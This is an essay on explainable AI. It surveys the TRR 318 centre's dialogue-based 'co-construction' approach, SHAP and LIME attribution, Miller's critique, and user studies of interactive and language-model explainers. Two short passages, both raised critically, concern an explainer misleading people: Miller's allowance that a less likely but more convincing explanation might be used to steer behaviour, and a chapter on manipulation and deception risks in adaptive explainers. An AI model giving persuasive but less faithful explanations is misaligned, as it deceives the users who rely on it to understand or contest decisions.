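# TRR 318 Constructing Explainability and the debate over explainable AI

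## What SHAP and LIME explain, and Tim Miller's critique

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It deals mostly with systems that learn from data, such as credit-scoring models or X-ray classifiers, whose calculations are too large for anyone to follow. Developers want explanations to help them find faults, auditors want to know whether a model relies on something it should ignore, and someone turned down by a bank may want grounds to contest the decision.

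TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability" is a research centre run by the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, with LMU Munich taking part. The German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded it since 2021. A second phase, with about 14 million euros in funding, runs from January 2026 to June 2029, according to Bielefeld University's *Renewal of TRR 318* (2025). In *TRR 318*, the DFG's public record of the project, the researchers object that current XAI systems assume explanations are "delivered", which risks a poor fit with what the receiver understands or needs to know. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* adds that developers' requirements drive the field more than users' requirements do.

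The centre's alternative is co-construction. The explainer (a person or system) and the explainee (the person who receives the explanation) decide together, as they talk, what needs explaining (the explanandum) and how to explain it.

LIME and SHAP are the best-known examples of the approach that the centre wants to change. Both produce post-hoc explanations, which means they explain an existing model that wasn't designed to be readable. Their explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. The faithfulness of such an explanation is how accurately it describes what the model computed.

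### How the two methods work

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the older of the two. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. LIME first rewrites that input as a list of components that are either present or absent, such as the words of an email or the patches of a photograph. It switches off random selections of them, thousands of times over, and runs the model on each altered version. Every altered version gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. LIME then fits a simple linear model *g* to the outputs of the real model *f*, choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error

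$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where *z* is an altered input, *z′* is its list of present and absent components, and π is the closeness weight. A cap on the number of components keeps the result short. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payout is the model's output. Start with no feature known, reveal the features one at a time, and note how far the output moves at each step. How far it moves for a given feature often depends on what came before, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

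$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features already revealed, and *f(S)* is the model's expected output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before feature *i*.

A hypothetical loan model with two features illustrates the resulting explanation. The reference applicant, who represents someone about whom nothing is known, has an average income and no existing loan. The bank approves applicants who score 0.55 or more.

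| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, no loan (reference) | 0.30 | Reject |
| High income, no loan | 0.50 | Reject |
| Average income, existing loan | 0.20 | Reject |
| High income, existing loan | 0.60 | Approve |

For the applicant in the last row, if income comes first, it adds 0.20 and the loan then adds 0.10. If the loan comes first, it subtracts 0.10 and income then adds 0.40. The averages are 0.30 for income and 0.00 for the loan, which sum to the difference between the applicant's score of 0.60 and the reference score of 0.30. The loan gets an attribution of zero even though, without it, the applicant would have scored 0.50 and the bank would have said no.

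### The case for post-hoc attribution

The calculations in that example are correct, and the method has advantages. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP only require running the model, so they work on any model. An organisation can keep its most accurate system and use the same kind of explanation to compare it with a rival of a completely different design.

SHAP also has stated axioms, which is uncommon in this field. Lundberg and Lee require that the attributions add up to the model's output (local accuracy) and that an absent feature gets zero (missingness). They also require that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs (consistency). They prove that among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three conditions, so anyone who objects to the result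 can say which condition they would drop.

Researchers can also check LIME's explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers simple enough that the features behind each prediction were known, ran LIME on them as if they were black boxes, and found that it recovered more than 90 percent of those features on both datasets. A fluent verbal justification cannot be tested in a comparable way unless someone ties it to the model's computation.

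The best evidence of practical use concerns people who build or inspect models. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3 percent. A version trained on cleaned data reached 69.0 percent on those pages, although it had done worse on the original test. Online workers without expertise in machine learning could usually pick the better classifier from the explanations. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it; afterwards, 3 did. The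 number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The group was small, all of its members had taken a machine-learning course, and they answered the same questions twice, so a second look may account for part of the change. Even so, the explanations clearly helped with the practical task of finding a model's flaws.

### Technical objections and replies

The zero for the loan is a case of *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on another. An existing loan counts against the average earner and in favour of the high earner, so the two effects cancel out when averaged. Lundberg and Lee's user study has a clearer example, an invented sickness score that was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley formula gives +1 to each, although curing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5. The way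 participants divided the credit agreed with SHAP much more than with the rival methods. That is evidence that SHAP matches people's sense of fair shares, which is different from knowing what would happen if a feature changed.

A direct remedy is to report interactions as separate terms. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that does this for groups of features of any size. For two features, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. In the loan example that is 0.30 − 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.20. The explanation becomes +0.20 for income, −0.10 for the loan and +0.20 for having both, which still sums to 0.30 but now shows why the loan mattered. Reporting interactions makes explanations longer and requires more computation. Ten features make 45 pairs, before any larger groups, and an exact calculation for 16 features takes up to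 65,536 evaluations of the model. *SHAP-IQ* (2023), by researchers in Bielefeld, Paderborn and Munich, estimates the interactions from a sample instead.

TRR 318 helped fund this work. The funding note in *shapiq* lists the centre's grant for two of the authors, Fabian Fumagalli and Maximilian Muschalik. DFG lists two more, Barbara Hammer and Eyke Hüllermeier, as heads of the centre's project on interpretable machine learning. So the centre is also improving the methods it criticises. The two aims are compatible because a system that discusses a decision with someone still needs an accurate account of that decision.

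Another objection is that the methods disagree with each other. If LIME gives the approved applicant a weight of 1, each applicant who differs in one feature a weight of 1/2, and the reference applicant 1/4, the fitted attributions are about 0.33 for income and 0.03 for the loan, and the linear model scores the applicant at 0.58 instead of 0.60. With the steeper weights 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, the loan's attribution rises to 0.08. Lundberg and Lee reply that LIME's weights are guesswork, and they derive the weighting that makes the same regression return Shapley values. This settles the matter for anyone who wants the attributions to add up to the score, but someone who wants to know what small changes would do has less reason to accept that axiom. In the loan example, the steeper weights come closer to the answer that person needs.

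Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues formalised this worry as a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). The theorem covers methods that, like SHAP, are *complete*, meaning that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and *linear*, meaning roughly that features which do not interact get the attributions they would get alone. Suppose a user must decide from the attribution whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. For reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks, the guaranteed rates of correct answers in the two cases cannot add up to more than one, which is no better than tossing a coin. This is because SHAP averages over inputs that may be far from the applicant in question, so changing the model's behaviour far from the applicant can produce any attribution, even if its behaviour nearby stays the same.

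A worst case over all possible models might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP was close to random guessing, both for determining which way to move a feature and for detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The theorem has exceptions, including linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest deciding exactly what the user needs to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the loan applicant, this takes a single query, which shows that the score is 0.50 without the loan. I find no comparable solution for someone who has not yet worked out what to ask.

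Retraining a model can also change which features SHAP ranks highest. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features correlate, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. Two equally good models can rely on correlated features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must flip between them. The proof is computer-checked in the Lean language. In their example of a credit model, income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, and across 20 retrainings SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found this kind of instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

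Caraker and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in SHAP, which computes the right values for each model. They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. This average is useful to a scientist who wants to know which features matter in general, but less useful to a rejected applicant, because the bank made its decision with one particular model and the average mostly reflects models it never used.

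### Miller's critique

All of these repairs make attributions more accurate or more stable. Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, complained instead that XAI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, while philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, looked for evidence in the reading list of a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 on-topic papers, four cited relevant social science and one built a model on it. Four tested their explanations with data on human behaviour. Miller and colleagues call the scan "merely illustrative", and a list of that size, compiled by volunteers for one workshop, can't support a stronger claim. They also single out LIME for praise because, although it drew on no social science, its inventors had used a series of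 human experiments to work out how people judge explanations.

Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019) contains the full argument and draws on more than 250 publications. Miller distinguishes causal attribution, which is finding the causes of an event, from explanation, which also involves choosing among those causes and conveying the choice to someone. On this view, SHAP and LIME provide the attribution, and the user has to do most of the explaining.

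Miller reports that people's why-questions are contrastive. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, and the alternative, which Miller calls the foil, often goes unspoken. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would account for either. The explanation for the approved loan applicant also depends on the comparison. The applicant's loan explains the different outcome for a colleague with the same high income, whom the bank rejected for not having a loan. Income is the answer when the comparison is with a sibling who has the same loan and an average income.

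SHAP handles this better than the critique suggests, because it already explains a difference from a reference. If the colleague is the reference, the loan is the only feature that differs, so it receives the whole 0.10. But someone has to find out that the applicant is comparing themselves with the colleague. Miller concedes that eliciting a foil from a person may be difficult or even infeasible, and suggests that a system could sometimes use the normal case instead.

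Explanations are also selected. People expect one or two causes out of many, and they favour abnormal ones. Faulty seals explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, though the explosion needed both. Extra information can do harm. In experiments Miller describes, people who predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied made less extreme predictions when they were also given irrelevant details about him. LIME's cap on the number of features keeps an explanation short, but LIME selects the features with the most weight in the local model, which may not be the ones relevant to the question.

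Miller's own survey includes evidence that complicates the case for short explanations. In a study of a song recommender, Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate and how complete the explanations were. Participants understood the system best when explanations were both accurate and complete, though these took more effort to follow. People may therefore prefer explanations that teach them less about a system, and a designer who follows preference alone could end up with explanations that please users but misinform them. Miller even allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better, if the aim is to get someone to act in a beneficial way. Such an explanation would poorly serve anyone who wants to contest a decision.

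Miller argues that people want causes rather than statistics. A student who asks why she got 50 percent in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class did too. She wants to know what was wrong with her answers, or at least why the whole class did badly. A bank that tells an applicant how often it approves similar people is also giving a statistic instead of a cause. Feature attributions are somewhat better, since they describe what moved the model's output, but they don't explain why the model learned to treat a loan as a good sign in a high earner.

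Finally, explanations are social. They normally take place in a conversation, and the explainer adjusts them to what the other person already knows. In one experiment that Miller cites, participants read a police report about a man who had assaulted someone in a school fight, then explained his behaviour to a partner. They said more about the circumstances if the partner already knew about the man's character, and more about his character if the partner already knew about the circumstances. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people explaining ordinary events to each other, and Miller acknowledges that the findings will need refinement before they yield good explanatory systems and won't suit every application. TRR 318 shares the emphasis on conversation but goes further than Miller, who describes explanation as a transfer of knowledge. In the centre's account, the explainee also helps to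 determine what is to be explained.

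## The case for explanation built in dialogue

Katharina Rohlfing, a psycholinguist at Paderborn and the centre's spokesperson, set out the centre's position with 19 co-authors in a 2021 founding paper. The group included Barbara Hammer and Eyke Hüllermeier, two of the researchers behind *shapiq*, so it does not consider attribution methods worthless. They argue that existing XAI treats the explainee as passive, takes too narrow a view of the social process, and fails to distinguish between different forms of understanding.

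Treating the explainee as passive follows from the common idea that a good explanation is an accurate and complete description of how a system works. On this view, the designer's job ends once the description is available, and it doesn't matter who reads it. SHAP fits this pattern because it gives the loan applicant, the bank's auditor and the developer the same two numbers, although they want to use them for quite different purposes.

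Some XAI researchers already adapt explanations to the reader's expertise, role or personality. Rohlfing's group considers this too narrow, because such a profile describes a person before the conversation starts, but their understanding changes during it. The group also points out that "understanding" can mean several things. Someone who wants to drive a car needs to know only a little about its mechanics, and a full account of the engine would get in the way. XAI has mostly aimed at the full account, although in everyday life a shallow explanation sometimes works better.

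This is why the founding paper calls the explanandum a "moving target". In its example, a deep-learning system recommends an unusual combination of further training to a job-seeker, who may want the reasons in order to challenge the recommendation, or may just want to know what to do next. After learning about the health services, for example, the same person may need to know something else. The designer can't decide in advance what the system should explain, so that has to be worked out during the conversation. The example suits the argument well, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses postcodes has a fixed question.

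### Monitoring and scaffolding

The framework relies on monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means checking, during the dialogue, what the other party has understood, and nods and puzzled looks count as evidence. Scaffolding means adjusting help to what they can currently follow. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) describes this in practical terms, with the explainer asking questions to find gaps in the explainee's knowledge and then adjusting the level of help.

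Psychologists developed the idea of scaffolding in research on how adults help children with tasks slightly beyond them. The adult withdraws the help as the child improves. In the centre's version, the help goes in both directions, since the explainee's reactions help the explainer work out what to say.

In simplified notation, let $C_t$ be what the explainee understands at time $t$. The explainer can't observe this directly and has to infer a model of it, $M_t$, from the explainee's questions and reactions. The explainer also has a goal, $G_t$, which is what the explainee should understand. Each step of the explanation responds to the difference between the two:

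$$\Delta(G_t, M_t)$$

The explainer gives more help or tries another approach if the gap is large, and the explanation can end once the gap closes. The goal may change along the way.

The formula identifies the quantities an explainer has to track, but it is far from an algorithm. Rohlfing's group lists among its open questions how to infer $M_t$, compute the difference and revise the goal $G_t$. Revising the goal matters most, because without a rule for changing $G_t$ in response to the explainee, the formula describes ordinary tutoring. A teacher with a fixed lesson plan also compares what a pupil knows with what the pupil should know.

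Researchers at the centre have since built parts of this into software. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes an explainer that forms beliefs about the explainee and updates them from feedback. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) treats the explainer's choice of what to say next as a decision problem in which the best strategy changes as its beliefs about the explainee change.

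Each conversation takes place within what the founding paper calls a social practice, an established pattern of joint action that gives people roles and expectations. The paper borrows a sequence of five "jobs" from the linguist Morek, who compared how children explain things at home and in class. The partners establish why the topic matters, settle what needs explaining, work through the relations involved, close the explanation and move on to other talk. An attribution method helps only with the third job. Roles also affect what people are willing to ask. The group cites a study by Howley and colleagues in which students asked a robot more questions than they did a human teacher, perhaps because they felt less pressure to show they had understood.

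The formula leaves all of this out. The group says so, and calls formalising it a task for further research.

### Evidence from human conversation

The founding paper cites a 2004 experiment by Clark and Krych in which removing every means of monitoring multiplied a pair's errors by eight. Both partners were human, though, and people have a lifetime's practice in reading each other's hesitations. A computer that misreads hesitations will adapt to confusion that isn't there, which could be worse than not adapting. The experiment also measured errors in a joint task, so it doesn't show whether monitoring would help anyone understand a credit model. Rohlfing's group accepts that researchers still need to check whether findings about interaction in general hold for explanations, and in 2021 it knew of no evidence on which kinds of scaffolding people use when explaining.

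The centre then studied how people explain things to each other. In an interview in Paderborn University's *Artificial intelligence*, Rohlfing reports that everyday explanations often begin as a monologue, after which the explainee usually asks questions, looks confused or signals progress. A system that starts by showing a SHAP chart is therefore explaining much as people do, provided it can respond to what the user says next.

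### The loan example as a dialogue

Suppose the approved applicant from the earlier example, who has a high income and an existing loan, sees the SHAP values. The loan's SHAP value is zero, so the applicant concludes that the loan had no effect and asks what would happen if they repaid it before signing. The system reruns the model without the loan. The score falls from 0.60 to 0.50, below the bank's threshold of 0.55, so the applicant would no longer be approved.

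At first, the goal was for the applicant to understand why the bank said yes. The question changes the goal to understanding whether the bank would still say yes under a particular plan. It also shows that the applicant has mistaken "zero on average" for "no effect", which a system could use to update its model of the applicant. It would then help to explain that the loan's value is zero only because its opposite effects on average and high earners cancel out.

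Querying the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues advised, only helps someone who already has the right question. Dialogue can help people find that question, but the answer must still come from the model. A fluent system without access to the model might well reply that lenders like to see people pay off debts. That is true for average earners in this example, but this applicant would lose the approval by acting on it. Faithfulness matters more in conversation because people easily believe an answer that fits their question.

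### How far the centre departs from Miller

Rohlfing's group says it differs from Miller in two ways. Miller describes explanation as a "transfer of knowledge", but the group argues that the transfer is only one task in a longer sequence. Miller also says that people bring biases and social expectations to explanations. The group finds this vague and argues that the expectations arise from social practices, such as the familiar routines of a classroom or workplace.

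The contrast over knowledge transfer is overstated, because Miller places the transfer inside a conversation or interaction. In Miller's imagined exchange with a program that identifies arthropods in photographs, each question changes what the program has to explain. When the user asks why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, it gives the leg count. When the user asks how it decided that the animal had eight legs, it shows a highlighted picture. It then refers to its training data to explain how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and says it didn't choose octopus because it only classifies arthropods. Miller adds that such a program must keep track of what it has already told the user and may have to infer what the user has worked out alone.

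Miller also discusses the philosopher Douglas Walton's proposal that an explainer should examine the explainee afterwards, because people can wrongly believe they have understood something. Such an examination amounts to monitoring. Other readers took the same message from Miller before the centre existed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) suggests that it is perhaps most useful to always treat explaining a machine-learning model as an interactive process.

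The user in Miller's exchange, however, does all the asking and always has a clear question ready. The centre wants a system that also helps people without a clear question, such as an applicant who sees a zero and decides there is nothing to ask.

The claim about social practices is more original but harder to assess. One way to test it is to check whether the same words work differently when they come from the bank deciding on the loan than when they come from an independent adviser. A designer can't do much with the idea until someone works out which expectations matter and how they change the explanation.

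### Earlier systems that used dialogue

Rohlfing says in the interview that current XAI systems treat explanation as "a one-way street". This fairly describes SHAP and LIME as people usually use them, but not the whole history of the field. Cawsey (1989), in *Generating Explanatory Discourse*, built a computer model of explanation in which assumptions about the user's knowledge had to change as the dialogue progressed. The resulting system, EDGE, kept a record of the user's knowledge and level of expertise. According to Miller, it updated this record by asking questions directly or by drawing conclusions when the user asked for clarification. Users could interrupt EDGE, which would deal with the interruption and then resume.

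This is close to the centre's $M_t$ and predates it by more than thirty years. The founding paper cites Cawsey, but for factors that a designer can determine beforehand, which understates what the system could do. But EDGE was a tutoring system and did not explain decisions made by an AI, and Miller describes its evaluation as anecdotal.

Miller guesses that the later wave of XAI dropped dialogue because the early systems explained rules and logic programs, which people can read fairly easily and which suit goal-based conversation, while researchers working on neural networks first had to find a way to produce any readable explanation. The centre's researchers have since made the criticism more carefully. *SNAPE-PM* acknowledges that the XAI community knows the advantage of interaction, but criticises most of its research for still providing static explanations.

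*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes Glass-Box, a more recent predecessor that is closer to the loan example. It answers questions by voice or chat about a model trained on German credit data. When the user asks "Why?", it gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and it gives further ones if asked again. The user can exclude or require certain features, ask "What if?" questions, and ask whether the decision is fair. To check fairness, the system looks for a reversal that depends on a protected attribute, such as gender. Because the model is a decision tree and the explanations come straight from it, they are always true to the model, which a neural network would not guarantee.

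Glass-Box would have handled the loan applicant well. Either losing the loan or dropping to an average income would reverse the approval on its own, so asking "Why?" twice would reveal both. Glass-Box would not need a theory of what the applicant understands. Sokol and Flach present this as an advantage, since letting users steer reduces the need to model their minds in advance.

This is a serious alternative to the centre's approach, and the choice between them depends on how much users can find for themselves. Listing every change is easy with two features, but 20 yes-or-no features allow 20 single changes and 190 pairs, so somebody has to choose which to mention. An applicant who misreads the zero may also never ask. Monitoring is worth the considerable effort only if a system can detect such cases more reliably than a simple menu of questions would. Sokol and Flach's work can't settle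 this, because they collected feedback at demonstrations for AI researchers and visitors to a public festival and didn't run a controlled comparison.

They also warn that someone who can ask any system of this kind unlimited questions can learn to game the model, or even to copy it. For example, a high earner with no loan, rejected with a score of 0.50, could discover that taking out a loan raises the score to 0.60.

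### The second phase and the sXAI book

The centre calls its approach social XAI (sXAI). *Social explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026), an open-access volume of 30 chapters, defines sXAI as systems that adapt their explanations to the user step by step, through interaction and as the context develops. These systems should recognise that different contexts create different roles, build on what each partner contributes, and use several channels, such as speech and images.

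In the last chapter, *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) ask whether adaptation and social interaction make manipulation easier, an awkward question for the centre. There is good reason to worry, because a system that tracks what an applicant has noticed also has a record of what they have missed, and a bank could use that record to end the conversation early.

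The second phase, which involves more than 60 researchers from seven disciplines, turns to context. Paderborn University's *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence* defines context as covering situations, settings, people and interpretations, as well as the knowledge that partners build together. According to the university, the programme treats context as something that system and user construct during the conversation, divides it into four types, and links the work to people's right to contest an AI's output. Two new projects concern large language models. In one, researchers study how people prompt systems such as ChatGPT for explanations. In the other, they are adapting language models to recognise what a user has already understood.

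This is a sensible response to the gap in the 2021 framework, which had no formal account of anything outside the immediate exchange. It also makes the theory harder to test. If the goal, the explainee's understanding and the context can all change during a conversation, researchers can attribute almost any failure to one of those changes, unless they say beforehand which ones they expect.

Paderborn University also says the first phase demonstrated that explanations are effective only if they take the recipient's perspective into account. The word "only" is too strong, because LIME did not adapt its explanations to individual students in the husky experiment, and most of them still noticed the snow.

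### Uptake outside the centre

The renewed funding shows that the DFG thinks the work is worth continuing, and the new projects show that the centre is busy, but neither shows that other researchers have adopted its ideas. The book is mixed evidence of adoption. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Japan, and TRR 318's *Toward a More Social Approach to AI Research* lists three editors from the centre and two from elsewhere, Kary Främling of Umeå University in Sweden and Brian Lim of the National University of Singapore. Umeå University's *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems* (2026) reports that Främling started a course on explainable AI in 2025 that includes sXAI. The idea has therefore reached another university's teaching, but through one of the book's editors.

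The closest thing to outside adoption in research is *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo and Guha, 2025), from the University of Amsterdam. It uses the term co-construction and applies the idea to provenance, the record of which data and processing steps led to a result. Provenance could help explain what attributions don't, such as why a credit model learned to reward high earners for having a loan. The paper's chatbot answers questions about categories that a machine-learning system has learned, such as "Oscar-winning actor", by giving a language model the conversation so far and the provenance record. It doesn't separately model what the user understands or compare that understanding with an explicit goal, so it resembles Glass-Box more than the 2021 framework.

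The Amsterdam work isn't fully independent either. Its funding came from ENEXA, a European project worth about 4 million euros that Paderborn leads, with Amsterdam as a partner. Axel-Cyrille Ngonga Ngomo, a co-author of the founding paper, presented co-construction as one of ENEXA's aims in a press release from Paderborn University (2023). On this evidence, the idea has spread mainly through the centre's collaborators.

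The Amsterdam researchers tested the chatbot on simulated users rather than people. A language model played six kinds of user, including a "curious citizen" and a "data skeptic", in three-turn conversations, and a second language model graded the results. Average scores ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5 for correctness and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. Kalo and Guha acknowledge doubts about whether simulated users can stand in for real ones. The lack of human testing is a large gap in the evidence for a theory about how people come to understand things.

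## Does dialogue improve understanding, and do large language models help?

Several research groups have tested interactive explanations on people. The most useful tests measure objective understanding, which is what someone can answer or do correctly after an explanation, because people can feel they understand a system when they don't.

### Early experiments

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group got all the explanations at once in a written report. The other group clicked on questions, such as what would happen if one attribute changed, and the answers appeared one by one in a chat window. Participants first judged a set of people by intuition alone. They then saw the model's predictions for similar people, with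 explanations, and after each one predicted the model's output for a slightly altered person. Finally, they returned to the first set and predicted the model's output without help.

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed 107. The groups had similar intuitions at the start, but the interactive group predicted the model better at the end (p = 0.004). The reported statistic implies that a random member of the interactive group would outscore a random member of the other about 65 percent of the time. The interactive group didn't feel they understood the model any better, and they were no more confident.

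The researchers also compared the 15 interactive users who improved most with 15 who didn't improve. Those who improved asked more questions, especially about changes to a single attribute. They typically asked which attributes mattered most before examining them one at a time, whereas the others more often skipped the overview or stopped early. Both groups rated the what-if answers as the least useful. More motivated people may both ask more and learn more, so the comparison doesn't prove that the questions caused the gains. But it suggests that some users won't find the productive questions by themselves, which is the centre's argument for a system that guides them.

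I have a reservation about the main result because the researchers added a meaningless attribute, work-life balance, and excluded participants who used it to justify their final answers. Those people had probably learned little from the explanations, so excluding them removed some of the failures the study was meant to measure. The system also offered only preset questions and didn't adapt to anyone, which makes it closer to Glass-Box than to co-construction.

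*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested free conversation. The study showed 120 people how three image classifiers had reached the same answers and asked which classifier would be most accurate on new images. The explanations came from LIME or from Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that influenced the output. Half the participants then spent 15 minutes rereading an explanation, while the other half discussed it by text with a human expert they believed was an AI system.

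With LIME, conversation raised the share of correct choices from 38 to 53 percent, while rereading raised it from 37 to 40 percent. With Grad-CAM, conversation raised it from 82 to 92 percent, and rereading left it about the same. These results are good evidence that follow-up questions help when the explainer is competent, but they do not show whether a machine can be that explainer. Zhang and colleagues had also picked images for which the better classifiers had the more sensible explanations.

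The centre's adaptive explainer, SNAPE, teaches the board game Quarto. Its first user study was Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp's *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (2023). Mindlin and colleagues cite it as evidence that interactive explanations can improve objective understanding but may take longer and satisfy users less.

### Newer results

*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* reports a later, larger test by the centre. The 199 participants learned Quarto from a fixed script, a version of SNAPE that tracked only their knowledge, or a full version that also estimated their expertise, mental load, attentiveness and cooperativeness. Only the full version produced significantly better understanding than the script, on both general questions (p = 0.028) and harder ones (p = 0.036).

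The researchers attribute the gain to the richer model of the listener. The data don't establish this, because the full version did not significantly outperform the one that tracked only the listener's knowledge. People who got the script also couldn't ask questions, and they received 80 turns of explanation, compared with roughly 146 in the adaptive versions. The extra explanation may account for some or all of the gain.

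*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Its 42 participants studied a readable model that predicts bicycle rentals, with charts of what each feature contributed. Half could consult a language-model assistant, and the rest had a fixed set of written questions and answers. Once this help was removed, the assistant group answered 50 percent of questions about the model correctly and the other group 47 percent, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The groups were also about equally good at identifying where the model made errors.

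Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this. I think it could, because their figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 15. Participants also made only modest use of the help. Still, a well-written guide is a stronger baseline than the single report in Mindlin's study, and it is a cheap alternative that any conversational system ought to outperform.

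*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) examines mistakes like the loan applicant's reading of a SHAP value of zero as "no effect". The nine people interviewed mostly read explanations correctly, but often made up an answer when they wanted information that an explanation didn't contain. A chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable further explanation often failed to correct the misreadings, because it never told people what was wrong with their original inference.

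The researchers built a chatbot that checks whether the chart on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either SHAP charts or curves showing how the output changes as one feature varies. Everyone then answered questions without the chatbot, and for some of these the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage who recognised this.

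| Help during the learning phase | SHAP chart | One-feature curve |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

SHAP users also improved on questions that the chart could answer, from 67.6 to 80.4 percent with the full chatbot, so the gains did not come from people learning to answer "cannot tell" to everything. However, the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, and no group used an ordinary chatbot.

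This is the best support so far for a limited form of monitoring. Kacper Sokol, who helped create Glass-Box and had argued for letting users steer, is now a co-author of a system that looks for misunderstandings in their questions. The system doesn't need a detailed model of the user, but it can't help anyone who never asks a question, and the experiment required participants to ask at least five for each example.

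### Can a language model co-construct an explanation?

Large language models can hold a free conversation without a human expert behind the screen. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, several of them from the centre, tested whether instructions are enough to make such a model co-construct an explanation. They used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, to explain Quarto, the sleep cycle or the formation of black holes. One version was simply told to act as an explainer, while the other was given definitions of monitoring and scaffolding and told to use them.

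Each participant talked to one version for up to 15 minutes. The researchers analysed data from 277 of the 300 who finished. They measured objective comprehension with 14 questions about the topic, and enabledness, the ability to apply what one has learned, with five more.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Monitoring and scaffolding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Users' rating of co-constructive behaviour (out of 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
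| Felt understanding, before and after (out of 5) | 2.4 → 3.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 |
| Objective comprehension | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The users noticed the difference in behaviour, but it didn't help them answer more questions. Neither difference in objective understanding is statistically significant, and Fichtel and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their expectations.

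Comprehension scores were more spread out with the second prompt, and the paper takes the larger number of high scores as a sign that the prompt helped some people. But the average stayed the same, so by the same reasoning the prompt harmed others. People who did more of the explaining themselves tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

One possible reason for the null result is that the model wasn't very good at scaffolding. In 14 conversations with the second prompt, a participant signalled that they hadn't understood. Afterwards the model's language became simpler on average for sleep and black holes, but more complex for Quarto. The researchers can't tell whether the model failed to detect the confusion or detected it and responded badly.

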